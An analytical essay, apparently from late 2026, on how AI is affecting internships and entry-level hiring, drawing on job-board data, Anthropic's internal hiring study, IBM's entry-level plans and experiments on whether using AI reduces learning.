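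Internship ads on Handshake and Indeed began to decline well before 2026, but the two sites' figures seem to differ for 2026 itself. In August, Washington Monthly reported that internship ads on Handshake had fallen by at least 10% in each of the last three recruiting seasons. The latest of those was probably the season for summer 2026. Together, the three falls would amount to at least 27%. On Indeed, internship ads fell throughout 2025 to their lowest level since 2020, then picked up at the start of 2026.

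A shift toward spring recruiting may explain part of the disagreement. Employers do 27% of their intern recruiting in spring, and spring's share of student recruiting is growing, according to NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2026). If employers advertised some internships in February instead of October, Indeed's count would look too low at the end of 2025 and too high at the start of 2026.

Students may also be moving from Handshake to Indeed. The share of new bachelor's graduates who created or updated an Indeed profile in their graduation year rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025. If employers follow them, ads could fall on Handshake and rise on Indeed without any change in the number of internships. There is no direct evidence for this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the ads on either site as a count of all internships.

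Some of the improvement in early 2026 was probably real. Collab365's *Entry level jobs mention AI skills twice as often* reports that job ads of all kinds on Handshake fell by 15–16% in the year to August 2025, but by only 2% in the year to March 2026. NACE's employers were planning to hire more interns at about the same time.

Permanent jobs for beginners did not recover in the same way. Entry-level ads on Indeed fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while ads for senior positions rose almost 15%, according to a later article by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Employers may have been using internships as a cautious substitute for junior hiring. Many small businesses in Drexel's survey said they lacked the staff and time to train beginners for long, so they relied more on interns and former co-op students to fill entry-level roles.

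### Software and other fields

The Handshake figures for technology and professional services fit the idea that AI reaches codified office work first, but they do not show that AI was the cause. In its explanation of the weak market for young workers, reposted in Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026), Handshake pointed to over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 and to higher interest rates. Government employers, which had frozen hiring, had the sharpest drop in ads in 2025.

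Indeed's data on technology internships look better. According to Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava, quoted in Briefly's *Tech internships aren't dead yet*, internships made up 2.7% of technology job titles on the site by 30 September, apparently in 2025, up from 2.2% in 2024. The share rose by nearly a quarter, so the number of technology internships must have grown unless technology ads as a whole fell by more than about 19%. Shrivastava called the rise notable because internship ads usually fall when other ads do.

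The two sites use different starting years, and Handshake's, 2023, was near the end of a hiring boom. Technology internships could have fallen far below their 2023 level by 2024 and then begun to recover. That is probably the best interpretation of the data on software internships, but there is little evidence of a recovery.

A national total could hide such losses. Suppose a country has 200 internships in technology, 200 in professional services and 600 in other fields. If technology and professional services shrink as much as they did on Handshake, their combined total will fall from 400 to 256. If the other fields grow by 31%, to 784, the national total will still rise by 4%, from 1,000 to 1,040, about as much as NACE's employers expected. Computer science students would nevertheless have 30% fewer internships to choose from.

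### Why internships got harder to win

The average internship on Handshake drew 109 applications in 2024–25, up from 62 the year before and 43 the year before that, according to KarmActive's *Internship Applications Double*. Technology internships averaged 273, financial services 192 and professional services 187. Handshake gave Bloomberg a figure of 93 for 2023–24, not 62, so the two figures must have been calculated differently. These counts end before the 2026 season.

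Applications per internship can rise even when the number of internships rises, because more students may apply and each may apply more often. Handshake found that 41% of the Class of 2025 had applied for an internship on the site by January 2025, compared with 34% of the class two years earlier. Anecdotal evidence in Fortune (2025) suggests that people who have already graduated are applying too.

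An invented example shows how much difference this makes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internships | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Students applying | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Applications per student | 10 | 20 |
| Applications per internship | 50 | about 115 |
| Students who get an internship | 20% | about 17% |

Applications per internship more than double, but a student's chance of getting an internship falls by only about three percentage points. Most of the extra applications come from students each sending more of them to compete with one another. The search becomes more tiring and each application is more likely to be rejected, but the number of applications makes the shortage look much worse than it is.

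AI makes applications easier to write, which probably increases how many are sent. About 43% of employers in NACE's spring survey said they had detected AI-generated applications. But only a third of students in the Class of 2025 had used AI in their job search, according to Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026). Students were already applying to far more places before most of them used AI to apply.

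Kevin Li, a student at Duke University, told Washington Monthly that he had applied for 150 to 200 internships, which he considered modest by his classmates' standards. He got two interviews and no offers, and spent the summer of 2026 doing research at Duke.

### What interns did and whether they were hired

In some offices, AI changed interns' work more clearly than their number. Jack Vu, an intern at a private equity firm in Houston, estimated that he gave 90% of his work to Claude. He spent much of the remaining time watching the World Cup or reading. An intern at the trading firm Susquehanna used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to finish in two weeks work his supervisor had expected to take several months. He then slowed down to make the remaining tasks last. He couldn't do more useful work without knowledge that only his colleagues had, and they were too busy to teach him.

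These two accounts show how an internship can survive after AI has taken over most of its tasks, though both come from finance, where firms adopted AI early, and were collected by a journalist who was himself an intern. The Susquehanna intern said his position existed to recruit future employees, and nearly everyone he had met at the firm was a former intern. Janvi Shah, who runs the e-commerce start-up Hue, said she would probably keep interns even if AI could do all their work, for much the same reason.

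Employers that take interns mainly to get work done have less reason to keep them. Innovaccer, a healthcare data company in San Francisco, takes 80 to 100 engineering interns a year. Its recurring revenue roughly quadrupled in four years, but its demand for interns did not grow with it. "Now one person can do that job," its chief of staff, Abhishek Agrawal, said of work that used to take four. Here AI held back intern numbers without any visible cut, so counts of internship ads would be unlikely to show the effect.

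According to NACE, employers hired 63% of their 2024–25 interns into permanent jobs, the highest rate in five years. Washington Monthly suggests that employers may be cutting internships that provide cheap labour and keeping those that lead to jobs. If so, the rate could rise while fewer interns get hired.

Suppose an employer has 70 interns it sees as future staff and 30 it needs for routine work. It hires 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so 62 of the 100 interns get jobs. If it then cuts 15 of the routine places, it hires 59 of 85 interns. The conversion rate rises from 62% to 69%, even though three fewer interns get jobs.

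NACE reported that employers made more offers to their 2025 interns and that more interns accepted, though more may have accepted because they had fewer alternatives. NACE's 63% conversion rate does not represent employers in general. In Drexel's sample of mostly small employers, about 60% of those with internship programmes converted half of their interns or fewer. NACE's rate covers people who interned before 2026, so it does not measure how summer 2026 interns fared.

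### The United Kingdom

British figures cover graduate jobs rather than internships, and they conflict. Bower (2026) reported in *Is AI Already Killing the Entry-Level Job?* that the job site Adzuna listed 8,383 graduate vacancies in July 2026, about 46% fewer than the 15,387 a year earlier. In October, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) found in its annual survey that graduate jobs had stabilised while applications had reached a record.

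ISE's members are mostly large employers with established graduate schemes, while Adzuna gathers ads from employers of all sizes. Both results could be right if large employers kept their schemes and smaller ones stopped advertising. That would resemble the divide between large and small employers in the American surveys. Neither figure isolates AI's effect or shows what happened to internships.

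### Summer 2027

By early December 2026, there was no reliable count of internships for the following summer. In NACE's spring survey, only about a third of employers had made their autumn recruiting plans. Of the 51 that described their plans, just over four in ten planned to hire more people and about one in six planned to hire fewer or none. These figures are mildly encouraging, but they come from very few employers and predate the autumn by six months.

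Total job ads on Indeed were 2.8% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). In October 2025 they were falling by 8.1% a year. Internship ads usually move with the wider market, so this improvement should raise them too, unless employers are adding only senior positions.

*Machine Learning and AI Internships* (2026), from the listings site InternScout, listed 1,179 open student positions on 3 December, many of them for summer 2027. It gives no figure for the year before, and AI is the field where one would most expect internships to grow. If NACE keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish employers' plans for summer 2027 interns in April.

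## What have AI companies done with their own junior hiring?

At Davos, Hassabis said he could already feel a possible slowdown in junior hiring at his company, and Amodei said he expected Anthropic to need fewer junior and then mid-level staff. Anthropic has since reported that the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026. But the company grew so fast that it probably employs more junior technical staff than before.

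Hassabis's remark is much harder to test because, in the World Economic Forum transcript, he doesn't specify whether the slowdown affected beginners in particular or hiring as a whole. A test would compare the number of new graduates, interns, student researchers and research residents that Google DeepMind took on each year with its total hires. If all hiring slowed equally, that would give his prediction little support. Hassabis is well placed to notice a change, but his remark on its own is weak evidence.

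### Anthropic's figures

The figures come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), a study by the company's own researchers, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues. The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary. Two of the researchers, Massenkoff and McCrory, also wrote the study that found fewer young people entering AI-exposed occupations.

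Juniors also fell from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In non-technical departments, they still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff. A company-wide preference for experienced people should have reduced the junior share there too. High interest rates and earlier over-hiring also explain little of the decline, because the company tripled in size within a year.

The tripling makes the percentages easy to misread. Suppose Anthropic had 100 technical employees and was hiring 100 a year, and both numbers then tripled.

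| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 | 300 |
| Juniors among them | 21 | 42 |
| Technical hires a year | 100 | 300 |
| Juniors among them | 27 | 27 |

In this example, the number of junior staff doubles and Anthropic hires as many juniors each year as it did before. If technical hiring grew less than threefold, junior hires fell. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports only that Anthropic still hires more technical staff than it used to, so junior hires could have risen or fallen. The growth in junior staff is more certain, since it requires only that technical staff grew by more than half.

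By headcount, the time Amodei foresaw had not arrived by mid-2026. But few employers are tripling in size. At a company with steady hiring, the same change in the mix of hires would cut junior hiring by two-thirds.

The timing suggests that Amodei was describing something already under way. Anthropic's job ads for juniors had been falling sharply since December 2025. In January, the month he spoke, its core technical teams began to discuss needing fewer juniors. In April, engineering and research teams made hiring junior technical staff a lower priority.

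In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. This is the most direct evidence that AI was the reason, though managers at an AI company may be quicker than most to credit AI. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that junior staff numbers grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work, which also gives this explanation some support.

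AI may have affected other departments even though their junior share stayed stable. The same account describes how AI assistants, automated reviews and outsourcing let Anthropic keep its office support staff small as it grew. If support jobs grow slowly at every level, the junior share stays the same but beginners have fewer openings.

### What managers now look for

One employee said that Claude's help for performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work unsupervised, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, thinks the managers have concluded that AI agents can do the well-defined tasks that companies usually give junior engineers.

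This is a slightly different problem for beginners from the one economists usually describe. Employers may worry less than before about a graduate's lack of deep technical knowledge, because Claude can supply some of it. They are unsure whether the graduate can decide what needs doing and notice when an agent has done it badly. Some graduates surely can, but that is hard to prove in an application with no work history.

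Anthropic has a lot of agent output to supervise. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Hochstein notes that in engineering and research, one person would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produced in a week, which is only 168 hours long. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond.

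Hiring more juniors would do little to help a company this short of human attention, because they would mostly add to what others have to check. Employees also spend more of their effort managing agents, for example by writing their instructions or building tools to monitor them, and companies don't usually give management jobs to beginners. An automatic classifier labeled 22% of chats as being about such work, up from 10% a year earlier.

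Wilmers and colleagues also checked whether agents' code was worse than code the same engineer had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed each kind. If agents match experienced engineers on this measure, there is less reason to have a junior write the code. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers may keep the hardest parts for themselves, and the main measure of deletions covers only the first 90 days.

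### Juniors and their mentors

An earlier study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), shows more clearly what happened to the juniors Anthropic already had. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. It published the results that December.

Employees now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer found it sad that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often", but thought junior colleagues got better answers and learned faster. Another said the tools made juniors more productive and bolder in their choice of projects. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their teams worked together.

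In Ide's model of training, experts can take on more novices if machines save them enough supervision time. If Claude answers most of a junior's questions, each senior engineer at Anthropic should be able to supervise more juniors. Within months, however, the company had moved away from hiring juniors. Perhaps the value of the juniors' own work had fallen faster than the time needed to train them.

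Some engineers doubted that juniors were learning the right things. People who debug a hard problem themselves gradually learn how the system works, partly by reading code that turns out to be irrelevant, but Claude takes them straight to the problem. One senior engineer, who had learned to code "the hard way", said that a beginner would need deliberate effort to keep improving. A security engineer said that Claude had proposed a clever but dangerous solution, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the danger. People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills, which Anthropic calls the paradox of supervision.

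The study is limited as evidence about juniors. Its questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people how many years of experience they had, but the main results do not compare beginners with senior staff. The remarks about juniors come largely from their more experienced colleagues. Participation was voluntary and the answers were not anonymous, so people who liked Claude or wanted to please their employer may have skewed the results.

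At the time, more than half of respondents said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to AI. The sharp fall in junior job ads came later, after Anthropic had released better models. This is the order one would expect if AI caused the fall.

Hochstein called the decline in junior hiring "both unsurprising and depressing" and, like Rayo, worries about a future shortage of experts. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system and a way to move staff between roles. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that one company's measures cannot solve the wider shortage of entry-level jobs.

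### Employers that chose differently

By contrast, IBM's chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced in February 2026 that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. She accepted that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had rewritten them. She said in Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) that entry-level developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding, and that new ones would spend more time with clients, on marketing or on building new products.

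Her main reason was that not training anyone is costly. A company that stops hiring beginners may later have to recruit mid-level staff from competitors at a 30% premium, and those recruits will still need time to learn how the company works. Fortune (2026) quoted her prediction that the most successful companies in three to five years would be those that had "doubled down on entry-level hiring". This is the training problem that Garicano and Rayo describe, except that IBM expects to gain by paying for the training itself.

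IBM declined to give hiring figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, so its promise is hard to assess. Tripling could mean going from 500 hires to 1,500 or from 5,000 to 15,000. IBM also counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, so some of the places will go to people with years of experience elsewhere. In 2025 it cut about 1% of its 270,000 jobs, or roughly 2,700, so an increase from 500 to 1,500 hires would not replace them.

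Cognizant's chief executive had told Kahn that the reason for hiring more graduates was that AI lets beginners do the work of experienced staff. IBM claimed only that beginners are worth hiring if the employer changes the job. Both companies sell technology services to other businesses and can send new staff to work with clients. A company that mainly needs code written has fewer other roles for them.

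Among companies that need fewer beginners, the healthcare data company Innovaccer gave a reason much like Anthropic's for holding back on engineering interns: each person can now do far more. Other announcements are less useful as evidence about junior hiring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) notes that Barclays plans to cut about 5,000 jobs, around 5% of its staff, and that its executives cited productivity gains from AI. The trade union Unite called AI an excuse. Even if the executives are right, a cut to total staff doesn't show whether the bank will hire fewer graduates.

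### Whether to believe the AI companies

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the *Guardian* that Anthropic's October study was written "from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares". The newspaper had reported that Anthropic might list on the stock market as early as November. Anthropic's product is more valuable if its agents can replace junior engineers than if they only help them, and Hassabis, as head of Google DeepMind, had a similar interest. Posada also noted that no outside auditor had checked the findings, and Anthropic did not release the underlying data.

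The objection is a good reason to want outside checks, but commercial interest doesn't always favour the same message. Five days before Davos, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. In July, McCrory saw no significant effect on the US labour market, and Fortune (2026) noted that unemployment had been only 4.2% in June. Three months later he co-wrote the study that Posada criticised. Google's chief economist blamed interest rates for the fall in junior jobs in the same month that Hassabis spoke of a slowdown. Reassuring findings can also serve a company that is worried about regulation, so guessing at motives is a poor way to judge whether a company's claims are true.

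The junior share of hires is easier to check than most claims about productivity. Researchers could compare Anthropic's figures with its employees' online profiles, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did for other firms. They would need to define "junior", but a fall from 27% to 9% should be large enough to show up under any sensible definition.

Even if the figures are accurate, Anthropic may be too unusual to represent other employers. Amodei said at Davos that its revenue had grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025. A company that becomes rich and famous that quickly can attract experienced engineers who would once have turned it down, and AI labs have always competed for experienced researchers. These factors could reduce the junior share of technical hires even if AI did none of the juniors' work. This explanation fits less well with the accounts of the managers who said they had hired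 fewer people because of AI.

Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic may be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it adopted AI early. This is a fair reply, since effects that depend on heavy use of agents should appear first at the companies that use agents most. It also explains how Anthropic's junior share could fall so far while national unemployment barely changed. But Anthropic's staff build the models they use and get them before anyone else, so other companies may take longer to reach the same point, or may never reach it.

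If Anthropic is a leading indicator, the junior share of technical hires should fall next at ordinary companies that adopt agents heavily, including those that attract beginners easily and have no special appeal to senior engineers. IBM would be an exception if it carries out its plan to triple entry-level hiring, because it expects AI to do the same junior tasks.

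## Can skill with AI tools replace an internship?

Skill with AI tools probably won't help most students more than a traditional internship would, although Hassabis thought it might when he told undergraduates to acquire it. Employers rate AI skills well below reliability and judgement, and beginners who let AI do their work tend to learn less from the work. Anthropic's managers do now look for people who can direct AI agents and judge the results, which is close to the skill Hassabis recommended. His advice is much better for students who can't get an internship.

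Hassabis argued that the makers of these nearly free tools are too busy to explore them fully, so a student with time to experiment can find new uses and become valuable to an employer sooner. He is well placed to know how little time AI developers have to explore their own products, but it is less clear how a student would discover the valuable uses. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published, Hassabis suggested pairing the tools with "another domain you're an expert in", or building them into a workflow. Few undergraduates have expertise that employers pay for, and someone who has never worked in an office has no workflow to improve, while an intern at least gets to see one. The Susquehanna intern who finished months of work in two weeks had both the tools and the time, but he couldn't do much more without knowledge that only his colleagues had.

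### What an internship provides

| Benefit of an internship | Can a student get it alone, with AI? |
|---|---|
| Supervised practice | Partly. AI can explain and correct, but it doesn't know what a particular employer considers good work |
| Proof of ability | Partly. A finished project is evidence, but an employer can't easily tell how much the student understands |
| Contacts | Rarely, unless other people use the project |
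| A route to a permanent job | No |

Interns seem to value supervision most. In July 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) surveyed 906 of its own US interns. Direct coaching was the most valuable way of learning for 57% of them. AI-assisted learning came last, with 3%, even though 64% of the interns used AI for more than a quarter of their assignments. KPMG probably has more time for coaching than a small firm, and some interns may have answered with a job offer in mind. The survey is therefore better evidence of what a good internship can provide than of what interns typically get.

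In the same survey, 72% of the interns said the internship had made them better at working with AI agents, which casts doubt on the choice Hassabis described. NACE's spring survey also found that 58% of employers gave interns projects that use AI. An intern may well learn the tools on the job, with someone nearby who can notice when the output is wrong.

A self-taught student has the best chance of competing on proof of ability. In NACE's survey, 59% of employers preferred that graduates' résumés list specific skills with examples, and a working program is a good example. But AI has made impressive projects easier to produce, so each one proves less about the person who submits it. A project done alone also can't show whether someone meets deadlines set by other people or takes criticism well.

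*Early-Career Skills Outlook* (Anandarajan, Gozu and Prisco, 2026) compares how important different skills are in early-career hiring, using Drexel's survey of 647 employers. More than 400 employers rated each skill from 1 to 5.

| Skill or quality | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.87 |
| Professionalism | 4.80 |
| Critical thinking and judgement | 4.61 |
| Teamwork | 4.52 |
| Spreadsheets and data analysis | 3.69 |
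| Prompt engineering and AI tools | 2.75 |

The employers typically expect beginners to develop technical and AI skills after they start work. They judge the qualities at the top of the table mainly through internships and co-op placements, in which students work for an employer as part of their degree. One small employer said it recruits mainly its former placement students because it has already seen what they can do and whether they suit the firm.

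These ratings are a limited guide to who gets the job. If every applicant on a shortlist seems reliable, an employer may choose between them on something it considers less important, such as skill with AI. Large employers also gave AI skills more weight than the small employers that make up most of the sample. The survey dates from the second half of 2025, before much of the reported growth in demand for AI skills.

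### How much employers want AI skills

NACE's figures for that growth come from its autumn 2025 survey, as reported by Kogod School of Business, and its spring 2026 update.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that require AI skills | 13.3% | 35% |
| Entry-level job descriptions that include AI | 10.5% | 16.5% |

In NACE's surveys, the share of jobs requiring AI skills rose from 13.3% to 35% in six months. NACE describes this as nearly a tripling, although the increase is about 2.6 times. That is a large change for six months, and some of it may be due to differences in who answered. The spring survey included 43 companies that were not NACE members, while the autumn survey covered only members.

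Job descriptions changed much less. If both spring figures describe the same jobs, more than half of the entry-level jobs that require AI skills don't mention them in their descriptions. When asked, 28% of employers said they were looking for candidates with AI skills, and 43% said they were not. Employers rated AI skills the least important of eight skills for new graduates, at 2.8 out of 5, almost the same score as in Drexel's survey. Perhaps many employers now expect beginners to use AI at work but are willing to teach them how.

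Job ads suggest even less demand. According to Handshake data reported by Collab365, 4.2% of ads for full-time early-career jobs mentioned AI in March 2026, about twice the share a year earlier. Among internship ads the share was 10.3%, more than twice that for full-time jobs. For some students, learning the tools may be a way to get an internship.

Whether AI skills can replace an internship also depends on which skills employers mean. NACE asked employers seeking AI skills to specify what they wanted, and 44 answered. More than half wanted graduates who could choose a suitable tool, and more than half wanted people who could write effective prompts, check and revise AI's output, or build AI tools. A student could learn to pick a tool and write a decent prompt in a few weeks, but checking a financial model's output or a legal summary takes knowledge of finance or law.

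### Job offers for interns

Students with internships get more job offers. According to NACE's *More Than Two Out of Five of College Class of 2026* (2026), 44% of graduating seniors had at least one offer before they graduated, compared with 55% of paid interns who had applied for a job. Paid interns with offers also had a higher average starting salary, $69,521 compared with $61,747 overall.

The difference of 11 percentage points is hard to interpret. NACE's 44% includes the interns, so the gap between interns and everyone else would be wider. But the 44% may also include students who had not applied for any jobs, which would make internships look more useful than they are.

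The bigger problem is that employers choose their interns. Students with good grades, useful contacts or a confident manner are more likely to get an internship, and would also be more likely to get a job without one. This selection could produce a gap like NACE's even if internships had no effect. Suppose a class of 1,000 has 500 strong applicants, each with a 60% chance of a job offer, and 500 weaker ones, each with a 28% chance. If 400 of the strong applicants and 100 of the weaker ones do internships, and this changes nobody's chances, about 54% of the interns would get offers, compared with 34% of the other students.

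| | Students | Students with an offer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 500 | 268 | about 54% |
| Everyone else | 500 | 172 | about 34% |
| Whole class | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |

Part of interns' advantage in finding work probably comes from the internship itself, because NACE's member employers hire most of their interns into permanent jobs. Some of those students would have found work elsewhere, but a student using a chatbot at home cannot get an offer from a manager who has watched them work for ten weeks.

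An experiment can separate the value of an internship from existing differences between students who get one and those who don't. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for one line, such as an internship, and count the invitations to interview. The same method could compare an internship directly with a self-taught AI project, which is the choice Hassabis put to students. It would still understate the value of an internship, because it measures only how employers react to a line on a résumé and leaves out what the intern learned and any job offer from the host employer.

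### Whether beginners who use AI learn less

Someone who follows Hassabis's advice will do a lot of work with AI, and might learn less about that work as a result. Several research groups have studied this by randomly choosing which learners can use AI, then testing everyone without it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a junior programmer's situation. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers, mostly juniors, who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

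Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap of 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) is large for an experiment on learning. It was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to catch AI's mistakes. AI saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. It didn't save more time partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing queries.

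Anthropic, which published a summary of the work, reported six ways in which the developers used the assistant.

| Use of AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
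| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. In this experiment, the AI users' lower average came entirely from people who let AI do the thinking. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may simply have already been better or more curious programmers.

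*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) avoided that problem by assigning students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version of the same AI that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their usual materials. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton. KQED, a US public broadcaster, reported that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Those with the tutor version solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as students without AI.

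Reports of both experiments give the loss as 17%, but they measure it differently. The developers' average fell by 17 percentage points. The school students' scores were 17% lower than the comparison group's, a gap of 0.19 standard deviations, which is about a quarter as large as the developers'. The tutor version prevented the students' loss, but the extra successful practice produced no measurable gain in what they could do alone.

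A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though only marginally significantly. Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, the average effect of AI on learning was also positive, at 0.19.

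Time may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin encouraged their developers to work as quickly as possible. At Middlebury, both groups spent almost the same time on the task, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Outside an experiment, many students would use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of interactions on a mathematics platform, found evidence of this. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems and built less knowledge from them.

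Beginners may also gain less from AI tools than people who already know the job. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. However, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults with less education kept a modest part of their gains after losing access to AI. This is weak evidence of a lasting skill, because the follow-up questions used to test it came straight after the task and concerned the same problem.

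### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

The experiments agree much more on how to use AI than on whether it helps on average. At Middlebury, students who had AI write for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI, but a week later, writing on their own, they had no advantage. Students who used AI mainly to explain things got almost no benefit on the first essay, but their advantage on the tests lasted. Only 9% of AI users just delegated the writing, so the estimates for that group are rough.

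Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign some learners to be steered towards better habits. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as hints in place of answers, structured prompts or required note-taking. In four, the steered learners scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, a tutor worked no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

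The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants. Access to AI improved participants' immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked the AI for solutions rather than hints.

A student working alone may not notice the harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a strategy game with AI's help and then without it. Those who had done best with AI tended to do worse alone, yet people who had received help rated their unaided play more highly than those who had never had help rated theirs. Only the group that had explained its reasoning to the AI most often clearly improved. The Middlebury students without AI also overestimated its benefit, guessing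 that it would have raised their scores a week later by about 25 points when the actual gain was about four.

The largest trial suggests that a teacher can prevent much of this. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors design AI tools for their own courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The trial covered 7,200 students, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools first. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

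The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, but all of them came from instructors who knew the subject and could see where students were struggling. A good supervisor could do something similar for an intern, while someone learning alone has to decide what to practise before they know the subject well.

Hassabis could fairly object that nearly all of these experiments measured whether people could do a task without AI, while he advised students to become good at working with it. A developer who learned little about Trio may have learned something about delegating to AI. If future jobs consist mostly of directing AI, a low score on an unaided quiz might not matter much. The debugging results are the best answer to this objection, because a person who can't see why code fails is less able to direct an AI that writes it.

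### If everyone learns the tools

Hassabis's advice also becomes less useful as more people follow it. He recommends the tools partly because nearly everyone can afford them, so rival applicants can learn them too. Once most applicants have the skill, an employer may still require it but can no longer use it to choose between them. This has probably already happened with spreadsheets. Drexel's employers consider spreadsheets more important than AI tools, but few would hire a graduate just for knowing how to use one.

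An internship holds its value better than skill with AI tools because places are limited. The limit also makes internships unfair, and a student who fails to get one can hardly be blamed for trying something else.

The best defense of Hassabis's advice is that access to a tool doesn't make people good at using it. Most students can borrow a statistics textbook, but few work through it without a course. In NACE's *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026), half of graduating seniors said they were not building AI skills, 33% said they were, and 16% planned to. Almost a third thought such skills would have little or no importance for their careers. A student who took the advice seriously in 2026 was therefore still ahead of most classmates.

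New models should also keep adding unexplored uses, so the students who experiment most could stay ahead for longer. But new models also make some skills obsolete. Careful prompting matters less when a model can work out what a vague request means. At a London conference in mid-2026, Hassabis described AI as the next programming language and suggested that the language might be plain English, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s Hassabis says a STEM degree makes you 10x better with AI*. If he is right, the scarce skill will be knowing what to ask for and whether the answer is any good, since most applicants for office jobs in Britain or America already know English.

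### What Hassabis later told students to study

Hassabis's later advice emphasizes that kind of knowledge much more. In London, he said that people with deep technical knowledge could use AI tools "10 times more effectively" than people without it. They would still need to know how to design a large program and follow good engineering practice, even if AI wrote the code. He also made a case for philosophy and economics. At Stanford, he guessed that an expert programmer could take on projects a hundred times larger.

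He gave no evidence for either number, and neither should be taken literally. But the idea behind them fits the experiments, in which people who understood their work seemed to benefit most from AI. It also changes the advice he gave in Davos. If the tools multiply what someone already knows, a beginner gains less from them than an expert. In that case, a computer science student would be making a mistake by skipping difficult courses to experiment with AI, and might be making one by turning down a chance to learn from experienced engineers.

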